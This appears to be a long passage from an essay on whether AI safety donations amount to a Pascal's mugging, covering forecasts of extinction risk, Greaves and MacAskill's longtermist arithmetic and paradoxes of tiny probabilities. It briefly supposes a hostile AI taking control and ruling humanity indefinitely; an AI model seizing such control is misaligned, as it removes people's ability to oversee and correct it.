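Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers among effective altruists, replied the same month in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). He thought it was easy to rule out the smaller number, because no serious estimate should ever be that low. To show how low it is, he imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him out of the laboratory. A meteorite hits him, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper in the street reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election, and that the winning lottery numbers match the ticket in his pocket. He had won the same lottery the week before. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for all this:

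10^−12 (tornado) × 10^−16 (meteorite) × 10^−15 (terrorists) × 10^−4 (those two candidates) × 10^−2 (a tie) × 10^−16 (two lottery wins) = 10^−65

Alexander miscounted the zeroes in Matthews's number and read it as 10^−66, so he said the story was ten times as likely as the donation making a difference. With Matthews's actual number, the two are equally likely, which is hardly more plausible.

Alexander was right that someone who writes down 10^−65 for a charity's chance of success probably hasn't thought about what the number means, though probabilities this small do exist. Any particular order of a well-shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 8 × 10^67. But his reply doesn't address the marginal probability, which a donor needs to know and which can be arbitrarily small, or negative, even when the baseline risk is large. If a gift is about as likely to speed up dangerous research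 as to make AI safer, a story about tornadoes doesn't help determine which effect is larger.

Alexander also defended using invented numbers, as long as large errors in them would not change the conclusion. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, estimated that an average doctor adds about four years of healthy life to patients each year. The same doctor could add 300 years by giving a tenth of a $150,000 salary to a good charity. Even if these estimates were wrong by a factor of fifty, the donation would still add more.

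He thought Bostrom's argument was just as strong, because only an absurdly small probability could make it fail. With 10^52 lives at stake, the same is true of almost any project, perhaps even the wizard's. Philosophers call this result fanaticism. Alexander himself agreed that the argument was philosophically shaky, but wrote that people working on AI risk neither depended on it nor used it very often.

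Other effective altruists were more conciliatory. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply by several of them, called the article well worth reading. In *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, Ryan Carey conceded that it was a bit awkward if people were still arguing from Pascal's mugging, since Yudkowsky had rejected it years before. But he thought Matthews had confused uncertainty with scepticism. Matthews had questioned whether advanced AI was possible and whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people, and had raised the possibility that AI systems would remain tools. Carey argued that none of these doubts pushed the chance of useful safety research below one in a hundred, and that someone who is unsure should guess closer to 50%.

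A 50% probability is a fair default for a single yes-or-no question about which a person knows nothing, but not for an outcome that depends on several such questions. If success depends on four independent questions, each at 50%, its probability is about 6%, and a donor still has to multiply that by the chance that a $1,000 donation changes the result.

### Wiblin's researcher and Lewis's pilot

Robert Wiblin, who had spoken at the conference, wanted critics to stop using the label altogether. As Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, explained, most people working on AI safety thought their chance of affecting the outcome was low in the ordinary way, like the chance that one more scientist brings forward a cure for malaria. He described what such a person might believe:

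1. Humanity has a 10% chance of creating a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) within 100 years.
2. There is a 30% chance that harder and earlier work can solve the safety problem.
3. Five suitable researchers, working on it for their whole careers, would raise the odds of a solution by a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points.

Multiplying 10% by 0.3 percentage points gives the team a 0.03% chance of making the difference, or 0.006% (about 1 in 17,000) for each member. Wiblin checked the third step by noting that five people would have increased the effort then going into the problem by 20%.

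Wiblin's example leaves out the chance that a superintelligence would be disastrous if nobody solved the problem. If that were one in ten, an invented figure, each researcher's chance of averting disaster would fall to about 1 in 170,000. With 8 billion people alive, that would still save 48,000 lives in expectation, so the case doesn't depend on future generations or distant galaxies. Wiblin thought it was completely reasonable to find his numbers far too optimistic, to doubt whether the work would help or harm, or to prefer waiting, but he asked critics to argue for these positions rather than rely on a dismissive name.

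One commenter answered that most of the arguments they had heard for reducing existential risk were like Bostrom's. Another pointed to a *New Yorker* profile that presented Bostrom's arithmetic as the reason for his work. A third was willing to bet that Bostrom gave the collective effort better than a 1% chance of success. This commenter saw the argument from tiny odds as a fallback to use against people who think the work will almost certainly fail, and advised advocates to resist using it. This may explain why Matthews kept hearing an argument that the leading advocates disowned, since it is the easiest one to use in a short conversation with a sceptic.

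Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, wrote in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that he was wary of calling the chance of an AI catastrophe "nonzero" because readers take the word to mean "very small". He put the chance at around 10% over the next 100 years and said he was not making a Pascal's wager.

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, tried to separate ordinary small probabilities from Pascalian ones. He considered one in 100 clearly ordinary and one in 10 billion reasonably Pascalian. He proposed one in a million as a cautious cut-off, because people routinely guard against dangers that remote. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flying hours, and Lewis thought that engine failure caused a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a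 million. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. A pilot who skipped the planning would almost certainly land safely, but nobody regards the planning as a case of Pascal's mugging. Astronomers likewise look for "planet killer" asteroids, although Lewis put the chance of such an impact at between one in a million and one in ten million per century.

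Lewis himself pointed out that whether a risk falls below any cut-off can depend on whether people count each act separately or many together. On his rough figures, someone who crosses a road without looking has about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury, but doing it every day for 70 years brings the chance to nearly one in five. He eventually suggested that people stop worrying about Pascal's mugging if the chance reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of grouping the acts.

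### The chance that one person makes a difference

These replies sometimes switch between the baseline risk and the marginal probability. Häggström's 10% is a baseline risk, and Lewis wrote that Pascalian worries were unlikely to apply to attempts to reduce a baseline risk of one in ten. In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley rejected both the claim that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging and the reply that it can't be one because the risk of catastrophe is high.

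His counterexample is a coin that God will toss at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and everyone to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to hand over the wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't influence the coin. A bet is Pascalian when it has only a tiny chance of changing the outcome, even if the disaster itself is likely.

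Thornley still thought the charge against AI safety work failed. He considered the outcome very unsettled. He also told his readers that they were at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they could influence someone who influences someone with power.

A short chain of acquaintances doesn't guarantee a reasonable probability, though. Suppose each of four links has a 1 in 10 chance of working, and a persuaded leader has a 1 in 100 chance of averting the catastrophe. The chain then has a one in a million chance of success, which is Lewis's cut-off. If each link works only 1 time in 100, the chance falls to 1 in 10 billion, which Lewis called reasonably Pascalian. These figures are invented, and most people could try several chains. A researcher inside an AI company could also skip most of the links. Thornley's conclusion may well be right for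 such a researcher and wrong for somebody who writes one letter to a politician.

In the discussion that followed, one participant defended the reply that Thornley had criticised, arguing that people often offer it when discussing what a government should do, and that a government can plausibly reduce a large risk if it tries. Thornley accepted this. He thought the missing premise, that the actor can avert a risk if it is high, was safe enough to assume for the United States government but far too doubtful for an individual. Another participant observed that work with a small chance of preventing a catastrophe also has a small chance of causing one, and that people in the field disagree about which respected projects are making things worse. Thornley agreed that the calculation should include both chances.

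A third participant, much like Yudkowsky in his defence of large projects, suggested considering many small actions together. If 10,000 people each lower the risk by one part in a million, together they lower it by a percentage point, and it would be strange to advise all of them not to act. The same reasoning explains why paying Pascal's mugger is a mistake. If he is lying to the first person who pays, he is lying to the next million too, so their payments add nothing to the chance of success. The test for AI safety is then whether a much larger field would make a noticeable difference. Someone who thinks the whole approach is mistaken would not expect 10,000 times as much work to help.

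### Comparing research with a vote

Both Wiblin and Lewis compared work on existential risk to taking part in elections. In an earlier piece, which Carey quoted, Wiblin put a volunteer's chance of swinging an American presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He had never heard anyone call volunteering absurd in principle because of these odds. Lewis put the chance of a single vote swinging an election at k/n, where n is the number of voters and k runs from 1 to 10 depending on how close the election is likely to be. With more than 10 million voters, the chance falls below one in a million, so anyone who dismissed all chances that small would have to give up voting in large countries as a way of doing good.

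The comparison depends heavily on how close the contest is. Suppose that N people vote, and that the result follows a bell curve around the forecast, with a standard deviation of σ. Let z be the number of standard deviations between the forecast and a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, the chance that one extra vote decides the election is about

e^(−z²/2) / (2σN√(2π))

The table uses invented values of 100 million voters and a standard deviation of two percentage points. It also assumes that the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million residents.

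| Forecast share for the leading candidate | Chance that one vote decides | Expected benefit of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 10 million | $30,000 |
| 52% | 1 in 17 million | $18,000 |
| 54% | 1 in 74 million | $4,100 |
| 56% | 1 in 900 million | $330 |
| 60% | 1 in 2.7 trillion | 11 cents |

The odds in the first three rows lie within Lewis's range, and a vote at those odds is easily worth an hour of someone's time. A vote at the odds in the last row isn't, because multiplying the odds by the stakes gives 11 cents. Nobody needs a separate rule against small probabilities to see that, which was Lewis's point about his own examples.

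One more AI safety researcher may make little difference, just as one more vote does in a lopsided election. In a postscript, Wiblin listed four possibilities: the danger might rest on a misunderstanding, the problem might be fairly easy, it might be a close call, or it might be almost impossible to solve in time. An extra researcher matters mainly if it is a close call. Pollsters can learn from past elections how far their forecasts tend to miss, which is where a value such as two percentage points would come from, but there is no record of past attempts to make a superintelligence safe. The value of one more researcher could therefore resemble the first row of the table or the last, and the voting comparison doesn't show which.

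The comparison works quite well on Wiblin's own numbers. If a researcher's career costs $4 million (an invented figure), a $1,000 gift pays for 1/4,000 of it. If the whole career has a 1 in 17,000 chance of making the difference, the gift has roughly a 1 in 67 million chance, which is close to the chance for a vote in the third row.

But the two cases differ in other ways. A research grant might make matters worse, while a vote for a candidate can't help the opponent. Enough votes are also certain to decide an election, but the safety problem may not be solvable with any amount of research. One critic of the comparison also argued that people vote partly to keep democracy working, so their willingness to vote is weak evidence that they would bet on such odds elsewhere.

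### Forecasts of extinction

Matthews worried about being unable to tell 10^−17 from 10^−65. Estimates of the baseline risk vary much less than that, though still a great deal by ordinary standards. The most careful comparison comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that 169 forecasters took part in a four-stage process with incentives for accurate forecasts. The institute also paid participants for persuading one another.

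The median domain expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The gap was wider for AI than for any other danger, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For extinction from all causes, the medians were 6% and 1%.

Both AI figures are far too large to be Pascalian, but a funder's choice between them can still decide a grant. In the earlier invented example, the $1 million grant saves 240 present lives in expectation if the baseline risk is 3%, slightly more than the health charity's 200, but only 30 if the risk is 0.38%.

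Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically. It made more sense to them if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely about dates so distant that no one could embarrass them over a wrong forecast. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

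That makes it hard to find out who is right by waiting a few years. On 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well, and both groups had underestimated progress in AI. This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' lower figure just because of their record. It doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, since someone can expect fast progress and still think it will be safe.

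The experts and superforecasters also differed in ways that had little to do with expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% compared with 19%), and commenters on the institute's announcement suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

A more basic problem came from a survey of the public, in which people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters were more used to thinking in probabilities. A commenter replied that this didn't show how much smaller the effect was. If asking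 for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers only a thousandfold, 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. That would bring the baseline risk close to Lewis's cut-off, even before multiplying it by the chance that a grant makes a difference.

AI researchers have given estimates of the same order of magnitude as the tournament's experts. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity.

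More recent estimates are often higher, and many come from people who chose to work on the problem because it alarmed them. The Irish Times reported in September 2026 that a researcher at Anthropic had put the chance of AI killing everyone by 2030 at more than 10%. It also mentioned nine expert forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. A writer who asked people in AI safety about the chance of extinction within a decade heard figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%. The writer thought the true figure might be about 1%, and noted that people who expect AI only to automate programming go into other work.

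Such numbers can also be wrong without anyone noticing. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, April 2026) used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe and credited it to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%, over 30 times as high. Hazem acknowledged the mistake in May, didn't know where the lower figure had come from, and said that other numbers in the post were probably wrong too.

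### Ignorance and the low bar

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz writes in her book *Prophecy*, which The Irish Times quotes, that predictions about AI are "all over the place because we are clueless", so we can learn little about the world from them. She regards predictions as guesses influenced by what people want, and suspects that some forecasts of doom are partly marketing. She also believes such forecasts can increase the danger, because frightened people may hand power to undeserving people who promise safety.

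The spread is a good reason to distrust anyone who gives an estimate as precise as 30.5%, though some of it comes from asking about different events by different dates. Cluelessness also doesn't support a tiny probability, because someone who has no idea whether the risk is 0.4% or 30% lacks the knowledge to be confident that it is one in a billion. Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which implies a risk of around 1 in 260 this century. Her objection is a bigger problem for a donor who has to decide whether a $1 million grant saves 30 lives or 240.

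Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that such uncertainty calls for more attention to the danger. His *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Medicine and criminal law also decide what has to be proved by considering which mistake would be worse. Emergency rooms treat many people with chest pains who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack would be a much worse mistake. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution mainly to avoid convicting the innocent.

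Price's main example of ignoring the principle is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before, engineers had argued for hours that cold weather might make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but NASA officials challenged them and the engineers' own managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

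For AI, Price suggested a very crude standard taken from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He criticized the journal *Nature* for a 2023 editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Major figures in AI disagreed about the danger, and Price argued that the editors couldn't have had the expertise to dismiss it with the certainty that such high stakes require.

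Price considered the objection that this principle would forbid almost anything, as long as somebody claimed that the disaster would be big enough. He called the objection reasonable, but answered that the probabilities claimed for AI were very far from tiny. Thornley's coin example shows why that answer wouldn't persuade someone to hand over a wallet. But Price was writing about which dangers a society should take seriously. The baseline risk is a sensible place to start for that question, because investigating takes little effort compared with the possible loss and a government can act on what it learns.

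At $5,000 a life, the price used earlier for a good health charity, saving the 8 billion people now alive would cost $40 trillion. By this rough calculation, a $100 million public research programme would be as cost-effective as the charity if it lowered the probability of extinction by only 1 in 400,000. That is about one part in 1,500 of the risk superforecasters estimate, and one part in 12,000 of the risk experts estimate. Critics of a particular programme could still doubt that it would achieve even this, or fear that it would increase the risk.

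## Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, its critics and the Future Fund's prize

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill gave the argument its standard academic form. They defend strong longtermism, the view that what matters most about present actions is their effect on the far future, meaning everything more than about 100 years away. They mainly consider how a society should spend its money. Their view holds if the best way of helping the far future does many times as much good as the best way of helping people soon. Their benchmark for short-term good was malaria bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

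### The sum for AI safety

Greaves and MacAskill assumed a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction over the coming century. They considered this highly conservative, because experts tended to say 1% to 10%. They also assumed that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. This second figure is their own estimate, and they acknowledged that there was no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. The rest is arithmetic:

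- 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, so $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000
- $1 billion is ten million times $100, so each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion, or 10^−12
- 10^−12 × 10^24 future lives = 10^12, or a trillion lives per $100

Greaves and MacAskill thought any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives was at least 10^24. The largest scenarios dominate such estimates. If biological humans filled the Milky Way, about 10^36 people could live there, so someone who gives this a one in a trillion chance expects at least 10^24 lives. Greaves and MacAskill understood why readers might dislike a conclusion that depended on tiny probabilities of space settlement, and they repeated the calculation with two lower numbers. Someone would reach the low estimate, 10^18, by giving a one in a billion chance to a settled solar system and ignoring everything larger. The restricted estimate,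 10^14, assumes that ten billion people live on Earth in each century for a million years and that nobody ever settles space or creates a digital mind.

The first row of the next table is Greaves and MacAskill's calculation. The fourth row uses inputs they gave as an example of what it would take for the argument to fail on the restricted estimate. The other rows and the column for the 8 billion people now alive were added for this report. That column assumes the catastrophe would kill everyone.

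| Chance of catastrophe | Share averted by $1 billion | Lives per $100: 10^24 | 10^18 | 10^14 | Present lives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 1% | 10 trillion | 10 million | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 10 billion | 10,000 | 1 | 0.00008 |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 10 million | 10 | 0.001 | 0.00000008 |

Greaves and MacAskill thought it unreasonable to hold all the pessimistic assumptions in the fourth row at once, though they admitted that this was contentious. Even under those assumptions, AI safety remains far ahead of bed nets if there are 10^24 future lives. An earlier draft, quoted by a critic in *Against longtermism*, used the same 0.001% reduction for $1 billion but only a quadrillion future lives. The main estimate of future lives grew a billionfold between drafts, but the conclusion did not change.

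The present-lives column is more informative. On the original inputs, AI safety saves about a third as many people now alive as bed nets do, so the case for it depends on counting future people, though not many. The two are equal at 25 billion lives, or about two and a half centuries at ten billion people per century. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% instead of 0.1%, AI safety saves about three times as many people now alive as bed nets do. A participant in the online discussion *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* estimated that reducing existential risk would save present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities if each percentage point of reduction cost less than $234 billion. Greaves and MacAskill's inputs imply a cost of $1 trillion per percentage point.

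Greaves and MacAskill applied the same method to asteroids, where the evidence is much better. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid over 10 kilometres wide will hit the Earth in the next century (1 in 150 million) and the cost of finding the remaining asteroids of that size (at most $1.2 billion). On the restricted estimate, $100 spent on this search saves 0.00003 lives, far fewer than bed nets, while $100 spent on AI safety saves 100. AI safety has the weakest evidence but comes out best because nothing prevented Greaves and MacAskill from assuming that $1 billion spent on it would achieve a lot. Their assumption may be right, but presenting it beside the asteroid figures doesn't make it as credible as they are.

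Greaves and MacAskill considered whether people can know enough to help the distant future. They wrote that a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have overlooked science and tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. They answered that people always have to act on what they know at the time. They also thought it too pessimistic to insist that AI safety research is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

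Unlike Bostrom's argument, which depends on counting possible people, the AI example can matter to someone who sees no loss in people never being born. In some of the catastrophes that worried Greaves and MacAskill, a hostile AI, or a dictator who controls one, rules a large population for as long as civilisation lasts. Many people would exist either way, so preventing this would improve lives without necessarily adding to their number.

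Their figures also apply to a neglected field. In 2021 Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focused on AI risk, and it spent under $30 million a year on the problem, so $1 billion was more than 30 years of its spending. Greaves and MacAskill weren't sure that their conclusion would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the long term. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney later distinguished a modest version of longtermism, which the standard arguments support, from a more expansive one that calls for much larger investments.

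### Society's odds and a donor's odds

Greaves and MacAskill called fanaticism one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They imagined a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die.

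Greaves and MacAskill replied that a society's chance of averting an AI catastrophe isn't nearly that small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody calls a cyclist fanatical for wearing a helmet. They estimate that spending $1 billion would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, ten times the cyclist's risk of death.

An individual who gives $10,000 has only a one in ten billion chance. (The paper gives the total here as $10 billion, but the odds match the $1 billion in the original calculation.) Greaves and MacAskill doubted that ordinary life contains decisions at such odds that nobody would call fanatical. Their nearest example was fastening a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, but they suspected that people have other reasons for doing that. They conceded that the objection might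 therefore work against a single donor but not against a society. They were inclined to think that intuitions about very small probabilities are unreliable and that the donor should follow the same reasoning as the society. They also pointed to work suggesting that every alternative to fanaticism has serious drawbacks.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

Nick Beckstead, who had investigated MIRI for Open Philanthropy, wrote the central paper on that difficulty with the philosopher Teruji Thomas. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) describes someone on their deathbed who receives a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, which looks like a very good trade. He then keeps offering new swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

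| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Someone who maximises expected years of life must accept every trade, because each one multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. After 50,000 trades, the person predictably dies that night.

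Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem doesn't depend on expected value. Suppose that for every prospect, some larger payoff would make up for a slight fall in its probability. A chain of such trades can then bring the probability from certainty down to any level above zero, and each prospect in the chain is better than the one before. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C, so the last prospect is better than the first. Anyone who wants to avoid this result has to reject one of the two assumptions, which leaves three kinds of theory:

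- Reckless theories accept the result, and favour a tiny chance of a large enough payoff over any certain good.
- Timid theories reject some trade in the chain, however much the payoff grows and however little the probability falls.
- Non-transitive theories accept every trade but deny that the last ticket is better than the first.

Recklessness is nearly the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas say little about non-transitive theories and concentrate on the other two.

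Timidity forbids some trades that seem clearly good, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a winning ticket starts a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers a new machine that saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people when it fails. That is clearly an improvement. The next model, with the same failure rate, saves 100,000 people, or 998 if it fails. After a thousand such improvements, the machine saves 10^1,003 people if it works and nobody if it fails. The chance of saving anyone has fallen only from 10% to 9.9%. If a timid theory forbids exchanging the first machine for the last, it must also forbid at least one of the improvements, although each saves ten times as many people 99% of the time and at worst saves one fewer.

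A timid theory can also make a decision depend on distant events that nobody can affect. The simplest timid theory puts an upper limit on how good the world can be. If civilisations in remote galaxies have already brought the world close to that limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing to the world's value.

Recklessness has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any guaranteed finite good. That brings back Pascal's original wager, which the finite version of the argument was supposed to avoid. Being unsure which theory is right doesn't easily avoid recklessness either. People who handle that doubt by maximising expected utility across the candidate theories must act recklessly even if they have only slight confidence in a reckless one.

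The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel drew a different conclusion from the paradox in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He thinks people can set formal decision theory aside when the values become huge, as they managed without it for most of history. His view is appealing because nobody would keep trading with the devil up to the 50,000th trade merely to remain consistent. A foundation that sets the theory aside, however, still has to choose between grants, and needs to know how large a value has to be before the theory stops working.

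### Wilkinson and Monton

Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor who can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria or to fund research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy minds to exist. Even if that chance is 1 in 10^100, maximising expected value means funding the research. Wilkinson's first reaction was "Surely not", but he accepts this reckless conclusion because he concluded that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse results.

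He gives little weight to the first reaction because people are bad at judging small probabilities. Jurors are as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence has a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance is 1 in a million, and experimental subjects have refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% risk of a catastrophic loss. Ignoring a 1% risk in these cases is clearly a mistake, but that doesn't show that it is a mistake to ignore a chance of 1 in 10^100.

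Wilkinson's positive arguments are stronger. Besides a version of Beckstead and Thomas's chain, he appeals to a principle about scale. Anyone who would rather have a 50% chance of saving three people than save one for certain should feel the same about three million and one million. Wilkinson argues that opponents of fanaticism must either give up this principle or let tiny differences in probability have absurdly large effects on their choices. He also argues that they must let events in ancient Egypt affect which charity is better today, and must often reject a ranking of two options that they know they would accept if they learned more. Anyone who wants to avoid all these consequences has to accept the positronium donation.

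Bradley Monton defends the opposite position in *How to avoid maximising expected utility* (2019). He would treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. He named this policy Nicolausian discounting after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714. His best argument is that people only live once, and nobody lives long enough for gambles with odds of one in a trillion to average out.

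Wilkinson agrees that this makes sense for people deciding about their own lives, but thinks it is less convincing in ethics, because what happens to the world depends on the choices of a vast number of people. If they all take long shots, some will succeed. That reply works better for independent gambles than for AI safety grants, which would all fail together if advanced AI turned out to be harmless.

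Monton's proposal also has technical problems. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could go in trillions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If each way counts as a separate outcome, anyone following the rule must ignore all of them and treat the chance as worthless. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. The repaired rule gives sensible answers in that case, but it is still timid and has the other drawbacks of timidity.

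The philosopher Nicholas Smith also defends ignoring small probabilities. He argues that because people can't calculate with unlimited precision, a rule that lets them ignore outcomes with zero probability should also let them ignore outcomes with near-zero probability. Wilkinson answers that the new cut-off would need the same margin of error, which would raise it again, and that repeating this step would eventually permit people to ignore everything.

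Any fixed threshold also faces Lewis's problem of how to group acts together. On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, with a threshold of one in a million, a government could count the effect of a $1 billion programme, but a foundation would have to ignore the effect of each of the thousand $1 million grants that would pay for it.

### How long the benefit lasts

Other critics accept expected value but question the inputs. David Thorstad, who edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Jacob Barrett, argues that preventing extinction this century is worth much less if humanity faces further risks in the next.

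Suppose ten billion people live in each century and humanity has the same probability r of dying out in every later century. After surviving the present danger, humanity lasts 1/r centuries on average, so the expected number of future lives is 10^10/r. The table shows the effect on Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, using their figure of a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk per $100.

| Risk in each later century | Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100 |
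|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^14 | 100 |
| 1% | 10^12 | 1 |
| 10% | 10^11 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 2.5 × 10^10 | 0.025 |

The first row matches the restricted estimate, so that estimate in effect assumes a very safe future. At 10% per century, AI safety still beats bed nets, but only by a factor of four, which is much less than strong longtermism requires. A small error in the assumed 1% share would reverse the result.

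Thorstad's result is especially uncomfortable for people who think the risk is high. If the risk is r in this century too, a programme that removes a fraction f of it lowers the chance of extinction by f × r. Surviving is worth 10^10/r lives, so the programme is worth f × 10^10 lives, whatever r is. Greater danger makes the programme more likely to save humanity but shortens the future it saves by the same factor. Even a programme that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life, or ten billion lives, which is a great deal but far from astronomical.

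The usual reply is that the present may be unusually dangerous, and that humanity will be safe if it gets through. If there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to 1 in 100,000 per century from the next century on, this possibility alone contributes 10^13 expected lives, or 10 lives per $100. The reply is reasonable, but it needs an argument that such lasting safety is possible. An advocate who expects technology to keep producing new dangers will find that hard to argue.

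Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020) examined a related problem, which is that the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill thought some would last, because extinction is permanent and an AI that took control could keep it for as long as civilisation existed. Tarsney allowed for later events that wipe out the difference, such as a second disaster that kills the people the first one spared. If such events have a constant annual probability, a benefit to a population of fixed size shrinks as in the table above.

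If a civilisation settles space at a steady speed in every direction, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. The expected total benefit is then proportional to 1/r^4, where r is now the yearly probability that something wipes out the difference. Making r a hundred times smaller makes the benefit 100 million times larger. Someone who gives the smaller r even a 1% chance should therefore multiply their estimate of the benefit by about a million.

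Tarsney found that the case for longtermism holds up well for anyone willing to maximise expected value in every case, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends on very small probabilities of enormous payoffs. So criticising the inputs doesn't avoid the dispute about fanaticism. A pessimist about humanity's prospects can get a modest expected future only by being extremely confident that the future won't be long and vast, or by refusing to let remote possibilities decide the matter.

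### A prize for changing the probabilities

In September 2022 the Future Fund published three probabilities about AI and offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis persuaded it to change one of them by a large enough amount. The fund was part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk. Its staff thought it quite possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", that the fund should concentrate on AI even more, or that it was funding the wrong parts of the problem.

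| Claim | Probability | Change needed for $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, losing control of it leads to extinction or drastically limits humanity's future | 15% | Down to 7% or up to 35% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | Down to 10% or up to 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | Down to 30% |

The prize rose to $1.5 million for moving either of the first two figures below 3% or above 75%. The fund defined AGI as systems that would transform the economy as much as computer programs that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. It also offered prizes of $200,000 for the best new statement or critique of its position on any of the questions, and smaller awards for other useful entries. Because entrants might not trust a funder to admit that it had wasted its money, a panel of superforecasters would separately review some entries and could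 trigger awards of its own.

Beckstead, who announced the competition, supplied the three probabilities himself. He said that he would be willing to bet either way at those odds, and that they didn't come from a detailed model with strong empirical support. Together they imply a 3% to 9% chance of a catastrophe from AGI developed by 2070, because they place the probability that AGI arrives by then between 20% and 60%.

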